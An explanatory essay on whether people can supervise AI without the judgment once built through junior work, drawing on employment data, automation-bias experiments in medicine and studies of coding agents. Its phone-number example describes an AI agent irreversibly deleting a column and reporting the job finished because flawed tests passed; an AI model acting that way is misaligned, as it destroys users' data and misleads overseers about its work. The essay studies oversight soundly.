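# Whether supervising AI requires expertise built only through hands-on junior work

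## What is the worry about losing junior work?

Many professions train newcomers by giving them routine work and having someone senior check it. At a law firm, a first-year associate drafts a contract, a partner corrects it, and the associate often has to redo it. After enough years of this, the associate becomes a partner and corrects other people's drafts. Now suppose an AI system writes the first drafts, and the associate tidies the wording before passing them up. Ten years later, that associate is a partner who has drafted hardly any contracts but has to approve the ones the AI drafts. The worry is that this partner will miss a clause that reads well but is wrong.

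Harker (2026), who teaches at the Wharton School and used to run the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Entry-level jobs were actually secret apprenticeships all along* that firms were paying to turn beginners into partners. In Harker's view, the beginners' drafts offset part of the cost, but firms never bought them for their own sake, since a partner often had to have them redone. Once AI can do the drafting, firms hire fewer beginners, and fewer people start on the path to partner. Programmers have the same worry. Hochstein (2026) writes in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that if the software industry stops hiring juniors, it will eventually run out of seniors.

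In this argument, hands-on junior work means routine tasks that beginners do themselves, with real consequences, while a senior oversees them. Supervising AI means setting the system's task, watching it work, finding and explaining its errors, and correcting or taking over the work. A novice is anyone still developing skill in the task at hand, including someone who has been a law partner for twenty years and moves into an unfamiliar field of law.

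Much of what novices learn from the work is tacit knowledge, which is practical know-how that people cannot fully put into words. Venables (2026), in *AI and Challenges in Workforce Development*, gives an example from computer security, where entry-level analysts used to sort incoming alerts by hand and so learned what "normal" looks like. An analyst with this experience may notice that an alert is odd before being able to explain why. A manual cannot teach this, which is why people attribute it to practice. Whether the practice has to be a paid job with real clients is a separate question.

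### The argument in five premises

Spelled out, the worry is a chain of claims:

1. AI systems make errors that people have to catch.
2. Catching those errors takes judgment about the work itself.
3. People get that judgment by doing hands-on junior work.
4. AI is removing that work, or the practice in it.
5. Nothing adequate will take its place.

If all five premises hold, the people who supervise AI in ten or twenty years will lack the judgment to catch its errors. If any premise fails in some occupation, the argument fails for that occupation. Each premise needs its own kind of evidence, and it is easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about another.

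Records of AI failures, and of who or what caught them, bear on the first premise. In March 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that customers could not check out or see prices during an Amazon outage, which Amazon attributed to a software code deployment. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, which drew on an internal email obtained by the Financial Times, reported that a company briefing had linked a "trend of incidents" to AI-assisted changes. It also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's sign-off for such changes. If the reports are right, Amazon's remedy relies on engineers who mostly learned the trade before these tools existed.

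But AI can also do some of the checking. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has an automated Claude reviewer read proposed changes to the company's code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* estimates that reviewing every change this way would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. The premise must also still be true when today's beginners would have become seniors, and expectations about that differ widely. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) asked people how much of their present job AI could handle by 2030. More than half of Anthropic's staff said at least four-fifths, compared with only 5% of US workers. Even if the staff are right about what AI will be able to do, people may not let it do all of that work unchecked.

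Researchers can test the second premise by giving the same flawed AI output to people who have done the work and people who have not, then counting the errors each group catches. Employers' behavior is weaker evidence. The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI* cites an interview in which Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company now hires more people with long experience because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before". That fits the premise, but Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that hiring managers there were putting more emphasis on autonomy and judgment relative to technical domain expertise. If a good supervisor mainly needs a sense of what is worth doing and which results to trust, years of fixing small bugs may matter less than the argument assumes.

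Career histories are poor evidence for the third premise. Nearly every senior lawyer or engineer did junior work first, so there is hardly anyone to compare them with. Better evidence comes from places where the training changed but the job stayed much the same, such as a hospital that cut its trainees' hours or an operating room where a robot let the surgeon operate without an assistant.

The fourth premise contains two claims, one about the number of junior jobs and one about what people learn in them. Payroll records and job advertisements can settle the first. Harker cites Stanford figures showing that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI runs about 19% behind that of their peers. Exposure is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work current AI could do or already does. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies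 that use Claude, likewise describes few layoffs but reduced hiring.

Anthropic's own staffing figures show why such numbers are hard to interpret. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that since early 2025, juniors have fallen from 27% to 9% of the company's technical hires and from 21% to 14% of its technical staff. But over the past year the company tripled in size and added technical jobs, according to the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn). If the technical staff has grown by more than half since early 2025, Anthropic employs more juniors now than it did then.

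Job counts don't measure what people learn at work. In the opening example, the firm kept the associate's job but took away the drafting, so a payroll record would show no change. A firm might also hire half as many associates and teach each of them better. In a CNBC and SurveyMonkey poll (2026), 35% of workers said that junior staff should not use AI at all. That rule would preserve the associate's drafting practice, but it might also make the job harder to justify in the budget.

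The fifth premise is as much a forecast about institutions as a claim about learning. Trials can show whether a simulator or a coached exercise builds the same judgment, but not whether an employer will pay for one. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) recounts the argument, made by economists since Gary Becker in 1962, that trainees rather than firms bear the cost of skills they can take elsewhere. Junior work eased this problem through a training bargain, in which juniors did useful work for less than it was worth and got teaching in return. Venables describes asking two professional services firms whether they feared for their supply of experienced staff now that AI was taking over the "grunt-work". One knew of the problem and was doing little about it, while the other regarded it as close to an existential risk and had started new forms of apprenticeship. Two firms prove nothing about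 the rest, but these two responded differently to the same technology, so the technology alone does not determine whether the fifth premise holds.

### "Only" and "usually"

The third premise has a strong version, that people can get the judgment only through hands-on junior work, and a weak version, that junior work has been the usual and cheapest way to get it. A good deal of disagreement depends on which version a person has in mind. A single group of competent supervisors who learned some other way would refute the strong version, at least for their occupation, but not the weak one, since the other way might cost five times as much.

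Under the strong claim, the fifth premise follows almost automatically. If nothing else builds the judgment, nothing else can replace junior work, and a profession must either keep people at tasks that a machine does more cheaply or give up on expert supervision. Under the weak claim, the fifth premise needs its own support, and the argument becomes about who will pay for the more expensive route and whether they will start before the present seniors retire. Hochstein's warning that the seniors will run out needs either the strong claim or a prediction that nobody will pay. The second of Venables's firms is betting on the weak claim.

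### Losing a skill and never gaining it

A partner who wrote contracts for fifteen years and has since only approved the AI's drafts may get rusty. This is deskilling, the loss of a skill through disuse. The associate faces never-skilling, the failure to acquire a skill because a machine did the work that would have taught it. According to *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, Berzin and Topol introduced the two terms together in medicine, along with a third, mis-skilling, for bad habits that people pick up by accepting wrong AI output. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge raised the underlying concern about industrial control rooms in 1983, before these terms existed.

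Deskilling is easier to detect than never-skilling and, in principle, easier to treat. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, argues that a decline is visible because earlier assessments show what the person could do, and that the remedy is to bring back the practice. Someone who never learned the skill has no such earlier results, so researchers have to compare people who trained with AI against people who trained without it, and the two groups may differ in other ways.

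Good results produced with AI can hide a lack of skill. Assisted performance is how well a person does a task with the AI available, and unaided performance is how well the same person does it without the AI. An associate with strong assisted performance may turn in excellent contracts for years even if their unaided performance is weak. For a supervisor, this gap matters most when the AI is wrong, because the AI's help is then the source of the error.

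Evidence of one kind of loss is not evidence of the other. A finding that experienced doctors got worse after a period of using AI would support a worry about today's supervisors but leave open whether beginners can learn. In software engineering, even the evidence on deskilling is thin. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists only industry usage data and self-reports, neither of which establishes cause.

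### Anthropic's study of its own staff

The best-known of those self-reports comes from Anthropic, which has an obvious interest in the subject. In August 2025 it surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them, and that December it published the results as *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025). Respondents used Claude in about 60% of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0 to 20% of it. Some may have taken the phrase to mean no checking at all and others a light look, but interviewees described a lot of checking, especially where mistakes would be serious.

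One security engineer recalled that Claude had proposed a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", like something a very talented junior might suggest. Anthropic interprets this to mean that only users with judgment and experience could have recognized the problem. The example illustrates the second premise, but it is limited as evidence because interviewees can describe only the dangerous proposals that someone caught. They also can't say whether a less experienced colleague would have caught this one.

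Anthropic calls the larger difficulty the "paradox of supervision", because using Claude well requires supervising it, and supervising it requires the coding skills that may wither from using it too much. One employee interviewed worried less about personal skills than about oversight, and spoke of skills that might "atrophy or fail to develop", which covers both deskilling and never-skilling. Others explained that someone hunting a bug by hand reads documents and code that turn out to be irrelevant, and learns how the whole system works in the process, whereas Claude goes straight to the bug. A senior engineer who mostly used AI where the right answer was already familiar credited that ability to having learned software engineering "the hard way", and thought that someone earlier in their career would need deliberate effort to keep growing.

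Many colleagues disagreed. One said that testing ideas faster had sped up their learning. Another admitted to getting rusty but did not mind, because the skills could come back if needed. A third objected that people who worry about getting rusty assume coding will one day go back to what it was, and did not believe it would. Even the senior engineer who was sad that juniors asked fewer questions said they now got better answers and learned faster.

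Anthropic's study did not measure skill, for example by giving engineers a coding test without Claude. The answers were not anonymous, and people with strong views may have been more likely to reply. The study is good evidence of what experienced engineers at one AI company worried about and how they thought their own judgment had formed, but it cannot establish that they were right about either.

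The working conditions it describes are also gone. The strongest models available at the time were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, and its success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks had reached 76%, up 50 percentage points in six months. Wilmers and colleagues found that by August, AI agents working under employees' direction worked six hours for every hour the employees worked. In September, Campbell (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. None of these figures updates the 2025 answer about full delegation, because none comes from asking that question again.

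The engineers of 2025 mostly described checking Claude's output by reading and judging it. Hochstein calculates from the 2026 figures that one person would need 424 hours to read everything the agents produce for engineering and research in a 168-hour week, so one person could not check all of it this way.

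## Is AI removing the jobs in which people learn?

The 19% figure that Harker cites comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). The paper uses payroll records from ADP, which runs payroll for firms employing more than 26 million people in the United States. The three Stanford researchers wanted recent data that showed each worker's age and occupation and did not rely on survey answers.

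The researchers limited the sample to full-time workers under 70 at firms that appear in the records every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which leaves between 3.5 and 5 million people a month. Each job title maps to an occupation, and each occupation has a score for AI exposure. The main score comes from ratings, made with GPT-4, of how easily a language model could automate the occupation's tasks. Software developers and customer service agents score high, and nursing aides score low. They then sorted the occupations into fifths by exposure and tracked employment by age within each fifth.

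Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three fifths. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (89 workers instead of 110 for every 100 at the start). Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the exposed occupations grew by about 10%.

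About half of the gap therefore comes from growth in other occupations. The 11% fall is more relevant to how many beginners are learning to draft contracts or write software. Total employment among young people in the sample fell by only 2%.

The gap arose because employers hired fewer new people into junior jobs, while most people who already had one kept it. Layoffs would have raised the rate at which young workers leave their jobs, but that rate has fallen since 2022, by at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed.

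### Why the headline number changed

The study's headline figure was 13% in August 2025, 16% in the November version (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) and 19% a year after the first release, but the 19% is not directly comparable with the earlier two. Those were regression estimates that compared more and less exposed jobs within the same firm at the same time, so that a firm cutting every kind of job in a bad year would not look like an effect of AI. The 19% is not adjusted in this way. Measured the same way as the 19%, the gap was 15% in the data to July 2025 and 19% in the data to June 2026, so it widened by four points rather than the six between the first and latest headline figures.

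The researchers explain that they now prefer the simple comparison because it "requires no modeling choices". The regression had also become less stable. Job titles are missing for roughly 30% of the sample, and between versions the team filled in many of the missing occupations and improved the matching of occupations to exposure scores. When they apply the August 2025 rules for choosing firms to the new data, the estimated decline for the most exposed fifth shrinks from 11.7 log points to 5.3 (at this size, a log point is close to one percent) and is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The decline for the next fifth persists, at 12.8 log points compared with 10.5 before. With looser rules both declines are significant, but the second-most exposed fifth still has the larger one, which is a little hard to square with a theory in which more exposure means fewer junior jobs.

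### What the researchers doubt

*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the researchers' own summary, calls these results "descriptive patterns, not causal estimates".

One reason to doubt that AI caused the decline is that the exposed occupations were already on an unusual path. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed, rose during the pandemic, peaking in mid-2020 at about 13 points above its 2018–2019 level. It has since fallen about 30 points. This is more than a return to normal after a boom. The researchers point out that the pandemic gains were gone by November 2022, and that the decline then continued for more than three years, to about 17 points below the pre-pandemic level. But some other lasting change that began around the same time could still be responsible, and they name disrupted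 schooling and remote work as candidates.

The result holds up less well after adjusting for education. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18 points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation reduces this to 9 points, which is only borderline significant. In a second sample of firms, the same adjustment reduces the fall from 19 points to 6, which could be chance. The researchers respond that AI may have its effect through education, because language models are good at what courses teach. If so, the adjustment removes part of the real effect. They treat 9 and 18 as the ends of a range. The data can't settle the matter because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates, which leaves little basis for comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates.

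In occupations where more than 70% of workers have degrees, which include the professions discussed here, employment of young people fell overall. But the AI exposure score was a much weaker predictor of which of these occupations saw the largest falls.

The pattern is also weaker in national surveys. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 points in the government's American Community Survey, which is within the margin of error. In professional services, information and finance, however, the gaps were nearly the same, at 23 and 21 points. The two sources differ mostly in education, health and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau revised how it weights survey responses. So 19% is not a good estimate for the whole American economy, but the survey independently supports the payroll figures for the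 kinds of employers that train lawyers and programmers.

### Do employers that adopt AI hire fewer juniors?

An exposure score doesn't show whether a particular employer uses AI. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) therefore used online résumés and job advertisements to look for adopters among 281,000 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised at least one job for someone to build generative AI into its work. 10,433 firms had done so by March 2025.

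Until the end of 2022, junior employment at the adopting firms moved in parallel with junior employment elsewhere. From early 2023 it fell behind, by about 9% after six quarters, mainly because hiring slowed. Senior employment continued on its earlier trend. Comparing juniors with seniors at the same firm in the same quarter also gives a decline of about 9%, so a general slump at the adopting firms cannot explain it.

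The timing is strange, though, because in early 2023 ChatGPT was only a few months old and most of the adopters had not yet advertised for anyone to install such a system. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for work they expected AI to take over, but they cannot test this directly. If the firms expected too much of AI, junior hiring may recover. When they instead count time from each firm's first advertisement, the decline begins about two quarters after it and reaches 8% after eight quarters. This is better evidence that adoption itself matters, although adopters are unusual. On average they have about five times as many employees as the other firms, and half of them are in information or professional services.

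Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, reached a different conclusion in Denmark. They surveyed workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, including lawyers, accountants and software developers, and linked the answers to official records of everyone's jobs and pay. The latest round, in late 2024, covered 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. Denmark had the same decline in early-career employment in exposed occupations, but the decline was no larger at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots than at those that did not. The estimates are precise enough to exclude even a modest difference. Using a chatbot also did not change people's average earnings or hours by more than 2%.

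Both studies could be right. Encouraging staff to use a chatbot is a smaller step than hiring someone to rebuild the firm's work around AI. The Danish records also stop in December 2024, so they cover only the first two years of these tools. And if employers throughout an occupation hire fewer juniors because they all expect AI to improve, comparing adopters with non-adopters will show no difference. Still, the simplest reading of the Danish result is that something other than AI was reducing young people's employment in these occupations, at least until the end of 2024. That result is the best reason to doubt that AI caused all of the American gap.

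The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, October 2026) reports that permanent hires of young people in France have fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since the end of 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the decline at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Fewer contracts also ended, and total employment does not differ clearly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms. This resembles the American pattern, in which workers stay in their jobs while newcomers wait to be hired.

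### Interest rates, remote work and older trends

American interest rates began rising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Higher rates make firms cautious about hiring, and a hiring freeze hurts people without jobs more than people who have them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether this explained their 18-point estimate by adjusting for how strongly each occupation had responded to past rate changes. The estimate barely changed. The test is limited because its measure of rate sensitivity predates 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how higher rates affected software firms. The timing is more persuasive, since the gap kept widening after rates had peaked and begun to fall. Hosseini and Lichtinger also found no sign that juniors at AI-adopting firms are especially sensitive to unexpected rate changes.

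A general slowdown in hiring is harder to dismiss as an explanation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that hiring rates have fallen since 2022 across age groups and levels of exposure. Something other than AI must explain the fall in the least exposed jobs, and it may also have affected some of the exposed jobs. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so people tend to enter them at 22 or later, and 22 is the age at which the study's count begins. A slowdown from any cause would therefore show up most among young workers in exposed jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that a similar gap appears in jobs that need no degree and among 18- to 21-year-olds, who are not affected by this timing problem.

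Remote work is the strongest rival explanation for weak junior hiring. Juniors working from home have nobody beside them to correct a draft, which could make them less worth hiring. One analysis of online professional profiles and job postings found that the link between AI exposure and weak junior hiring no longer held once it controlled for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran the same equation on the payroll data and found the opposite, as the AI link grew stronger and the remote-work link shrank. They attribute the difference to the data, though the two analyses also define juniors differently, one by estimated seniority and the other by age. The two causes will be hard to separate because they affect the same jobs. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026), which reports a 28% fall in junior hires in French office jobs,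 points out that the easier a job is to do from home, the easier it is to automate.

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) also found some connection with remote work. Its main finding was that unemployment among recent American graduates did not jump in the summer of 2026, compared either with earlier summers or with older graduates and young people without degrees. The conclusion was the same when graduates who wanted a job but were not counted as unemployed were included. This is reassuring about graduates' incomes but less so about their training, because a law graduate who manages a café counts as employed but isn't learning to read contracts.

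Some of the decline in young people's share of jobs began long before any of these causes. Bianchi and Paradisi (2026), in *The Age Divide in the American Workplace*, calculate that the share of full-time private-sector jobs held by workers aged 20 to 24 fell by 7 percentage points between 1976 and 2024, as older people stayed in work longer. Such a gradual decline cannot explain why exposed and unexposed occupations diverged after 2022, but it does mean that the normal level of junior hiring was already shrinking relative to the workforce before AI arrived.

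The best evidence that AI plays some part in the fall in young people's employment comes from how people use it. Anthropic classifies conversations with Claude by whether the user hands over a task or works through it with the model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment fell in occupations where handing over is common, by about 10% for each standard deviation increase in such use. The fall was about 4% for people aged 26 to 30 and smaller at older ages. Working through tasks with the model had no clear relation to young people's employment. The fall for young workers in the most exposed jobs was also steepest in the states that use Claude most. Theories about interest rates or schooling do not predict this combination.

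Together, the studies make it likely that AI has reduced entry-level hiring in some American office occupations, but nobody has a trustworthy estimate of how much. If remote work turns out to explain more of the decline in hiring, the fourth premise will be wrong about the cause, but the people who were not hired will still have missed the same practice.

### Codified and tacit knowledge

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI would harm beginners' employment first because it may replace codified knowledge, the kind that people can write down and teach in courses, while making tacit knowledge more valuable. To test this, they had a language model read descriptions of 7,514 job titles and score each job from 1 to 10 on how much it relies on each kind of knowledge. (This method appears in the paper's appendix. The main text instead describes an index of education and experience requirements.)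 Young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, while employment of mid-career and senior workers grew faster in those that rely heavily on tacit knowledge.

After adjusting for the share of graduates, the codified pattern is no longer significant, which is unsurprising because codified knowledge is more or less what universities teach. The tacit pattern for experienced workers remains, and it fits the second premise, since employers seem to want more of the people whose knowledge comes from experience.

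The study does not support the third premise, because it assumed where tacit knowledge comes from and did not test it. The instructions to the scoring model defined tacit knowledge as something people acquire through practice, mentorship and repeated exposure to real situations. They also listed law, medicine and programming as codified fields, so the scores are too coarse to isolate the part of a lawyer's knowledge needed to catch a bad clause.

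### Fewer jobs, or emptier ones?

None of these counts measures what the remaining juniors do, but Hosseini and Lichtinger come closest by studying the tasks in job advertisements. They used a language model to match each of 355,000 advertisements from a sample of 1,000 firms to a standard list of tasks, then compared advertisements from before and after ChatGPT's release. At AI-adopting firms, the tasks most exposed to AI declined in junior advertisements relative to the least exposed tasks, by 15 to 17 percentage points more than at other firms. Senior advertisements showed no such change. The junior result alone is only borderline significant, though the contrast with seniors is somewhat firmer.

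Hosseini and Lichtinger also looked for senior tasks moving to juniors. If AI makes beginners more capable, firms might give them more advanced work, and juniors would get harder practice sooner. The job advertisements showed no measurable sign of this. On this evidence, the remaining junior jobs have lost some routine work and gained little advanced work. Juniors would then have less to offer employers in return for training.

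However, job advertisements are only a rough guide to the work people do. A firm may stop mentioning document review and still assign it, or keep mentioning it while an AI does most of it. Advertisements may also omit new kinds of work. In Humlum and Vestergaard's survey, about 17% of chatbot users at workplaces that promoted the tools had taken on new tasks because of them, and some of those tasks were checking AI output. The figure covers workers of all ages, and the survey did not measure whether they learned anything from checking.

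Today's payrolls also can't show whether senior workers will be scarce later. Someone who left college at 22 in 2023 and failed to find a junior job was only about 25 in mid-2026. Some of these people may start at 27 and become senior a few years late, while others will have settled into different careers.

Even a permanent fall in junior hiring need not produce an equal fall in the number of seniors, because most professions train more beginners than they promote. Suppose a law firm used to hire 100 associates and make 20 of them partners. If it now hires 81, it can still produce 20 partners by promoting about a quarter of them instead of a fifth, if enough of them are good and choose to stay. There are faint signs of such a shift. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that juniors at firms that adopted AI had become less likely to leave and very slightly more likely to be promoted. The firm may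 also need fewer partners if AI lets each one handle more clients, or more partners if every AI draft needs careful review.

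## Do people who have done the work catch more AI errors?

Suppose an online shop wants to convert its customers' phone numbers from free text to a standard numeric format, and an engineer gives the job to an AI agent. The agent writes a script that copies each number into a new column, leaves the new entry blank if it cannot read the old one, then deletes the old column. The script passes every automated test because the test database contains only made-up ten-digit numbers. In the real database, thousands of entries include notes like "ext. 12" or "ask for Maria". When the engineer runs the script, those customers' numbers are lost.

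Supervising this agent involves specifying the task, monitoring its work, detecting errors, diagnosing them, and repairing the damage or taking over. Each of these draws on some mix of knowledge about the work, the AI tool and the local situation.

An engineer who has changed live databases before would specify, from knowledge of the work, that the old column must stay until someone has checked the new one. But even an excellent engineer who joined last week would lack the local knowledge that the sales staff type notes into the phone field.

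Monitoring depends more on knowing the tool. The engineer might have learned that this agent reports a job as finished once the tests pass, or that it deletes things without asking. Knowing the work still helps the engineer choose which step to watch, since deleting a column is harder to undo than adding one.

The error is hard to detect because nothing looks broken. The engineer has to suspect that the test data are cleaner than the real data, which takes knowledge of the work, and then count the blank phone numbers before and after. Recognizing that 4,000 blanks is too many takes local knowledge. To diagnose the error, the engineer has to work out that the conversion fails on any entry containing letters, rather than, say, that the copying stopped halfway. That mostly takes knowledge of the work.

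Repairing the damage again requires knowledge of the local situation. Restoring last night's backup would recover the phone numbers but erase this morning's orders, so the engineer has to restore only the phone number column. That requires knowing where the backups are and who can approve using them. If the agent can't be trusted with the repair, the engineer also has to be able to write the script by hand.

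The second premise, that catching errors takes judgment about the work itself, is therefore most plausible for detection and diagnosis. A junior may know the tool better than a senior does, and people can have local knowledge without doing the job. Anyone on the sales team could have warned the engineer about the notes, even if they had never written code.

### Wrong suggestions about medical images

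Most experiments that compare experience levels test only detection. Many of them come from medicine, where researchers can show the same wrong suggestion to beginners and experts. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how likely a finding is to be cancer. Each mammogram came with a grade that the radiologists believed an AI system had suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were deliberately wrong.

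| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The group sizes come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, which publishes the journal. The release also reports that the very experienced group averaged more than 15 years in the job.

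Experience made almost no difference to the radiologists' accuracy when the AI was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still misread most of these mammograms. All three groups showed automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong.

Applied to the 40 mammograms, these rates imply that the very experienced radiologists graded about 71% correctly and the inexperienced ones about 62%. Someone who accepted every suggestion without looking would have scored 70%. The beginners' checking made the results worse, because they rejected too many good suggestions and caught too few bad ones. (This counts all errors equally, although missing a cancer is worse than ordering a needless scan.)

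Every mammogram in the study came with a suggestion, so the study cannot show how the radiologists would have graded the images unaided. The beginners might have got some of them wrong anyway. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, also cautions against applying the figures directly to practice, because the advice was simulated and did not come from a real product.

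*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) avoided both problems. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's arteries, with and without a commercial AI system, in sessions at least four weeks apart. The study compared how radiologists with different levels of experience rated the places where the AI had raised a false alarm. Without the AI, the inexperienced radiologists confidently ruled out an aneurysm in 19 of 30 ratings, the moderately experienced in 18 and the very experienced in 19. With the false alarms on the screen, the inexperienced group ruled one out in only 7, the moderately experienced in 14 and the very experienced still in 19.

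On these images, the beginners could recognize a normal artery but seem to have lacked the confidence to trust their own reading when the AI disagreed. That is a different weakness from the one the argument describes, and perhaps an easier one to fix. The beginners were also less skilled overall. Unaided, they found only 69% of the real aneurysms, while the other groups found at least 94%. With the AI, the beginners found all of them. The study had only three radiologists per group, so one unusual person could have changed the pattern. Experience also does not remove every reason to follow an AI, since two of the nine radiologists said they would feel legally obliged to follow up its findings even if they doubted them.

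In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025), eight pathologists examined 115 slides of tissue from the larynx with and without AI. Overall, the AI raised the share of invasive cancers they recognized from 83% to 89%. But five times, a pathologist who recognized a cancer unaided missed it when the AI got it wrong, and missed cancers are usually more dangerous than false alarms.

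Two head and neck specialists who missed cancers in this way still graded the tissue as severely abnormal, one of them even though the AI suggested a milder grade. A newly certified pathologist and a community pathologist from outside the specialty accepted AI grades of mildly abnormal or normal, although the AI had marked these predictions as low-confidence. The community pathologist may have had many years of experience, but not with this kind of tissue. These are only a handful of readings, but they suggest that experience has to match the task.

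Pathologists also overruled the AI when they should not have. They disagreed with it in 32% of cases, but corrected an AI error in only about 30% of those. Being willing to overrule an AI helps only if reviewers have some ability to tell when it is wrong.

Experience made the largest difference in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026). Twenty radiology residents, doctors training in the specialty, read descriptions of 15 invented breast cases. Each came with an AI estimate of the cancer risk, which either fitted the experts' diagnosis or was badly wrong. Residents in their first three years chose the right next step, such as a biopsy, in 77% of cases when the estimate was good and 45% when it was bad. Residents in their fourth and fifth years, who had all completed a rotation in breast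 imaging, scored 91% with good estimates and 89% with bad ones.

We can't conclude that these trainees were better at resisting bad advice than the 15-year veterans in the mammogram study, because the trainees worked from written descriptions that had already picked out what mattered in the image. The bad estimates were also typically about 40 percentage points away from the good ones, which should have made them easier to reject. Even the junior residents trusted the bad estimates somewhat less than the good ones.

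Other studies confirm that wrong advice harms beginners more, but they differ on who gains from right advice. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of radiography, wrong AI feedback reduced students' accuracy by 9.6 points, compared with 4.8 points for all participants. Correct feedback raised accuracy by about 13 points, both among students and overall. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, non-experts were more likely than experts to use correct advice to fix a wrong answer, while experts were more likely to abandon a right answer even when it matched the AI's. But in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a study of collapsed lungs, emergency specialists improved by 42.6 points on subtle cases with the AI's help. Expert supervisors may therefore be harder to mislead but still miss much that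 the AI would catch.

### Developers and coding agents

Evidence from software is less direct, because most of it records what developers do with AI-written code rather than which errors they miss. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (Cynthia, Das and Roy, 2026) examined 9,427 code changes that AI agents had proposed to public software projects by August 2025. It compared core developers, roughly the top fifth by contribution to a project, with everyone else. Core developers accepted 11.2% of the agents' changes without running any automated checks, compared with 19.1% for the others. But the two groups did not differ significantly in the kinds of problems they raised in review or in how much of the agents' code they rewrote.

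"Core" here means familiar with one project, so the comparison reflects knowledge of that project as much as skill. An occasional contributor may be a senior engineer elsewhere. Running the automated checks also would not have protected the shop's phone numbers, because the script passed those checks.

Studies of how developers work suggest that experience matters early, when they specify the task. Feng and Yun (2026) found that experienced developers kept control by delegating in detail, while novices struggled between relying on AI too much and avoiding it. The senior developers steered the tools with instincts they had formed before AI, much as Anthropic's engineers described doing in 2025. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), based on 13 observations and a survey of 99 developers with at least three years' experience, also describes careful planning and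 close supervision. But its participants did not always read the code that agents wrote, and the study included no novices for comparison.

*Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025) reports a debugging experiment in which novices solved more problems with a language model's help, but programmers with at least five years' experience did somewhat better without it.

The largest dataset also covers diagnosis and repair. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzes about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude read each transcript and rated the user's expertise in the task. Novices reached "verified success", meaning success backed by hard evidence such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28 to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Among sessions that ran into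 trouble, 4% of novices' and 15% of experts' still reached verified success. Novices gave up without producing any code in 19% of troubled sessions, compared with 5 to 7% for everyone else.

These comparisons adjust for the type and estimated value of the task, but the expertise rating is partly circular. One sign Claude used to rate expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, which depends in part on how the session went. The measure of success is also a poor test of supervision. The script that deleted the phone numbers passed its tests, so it could have counted as a verified success.

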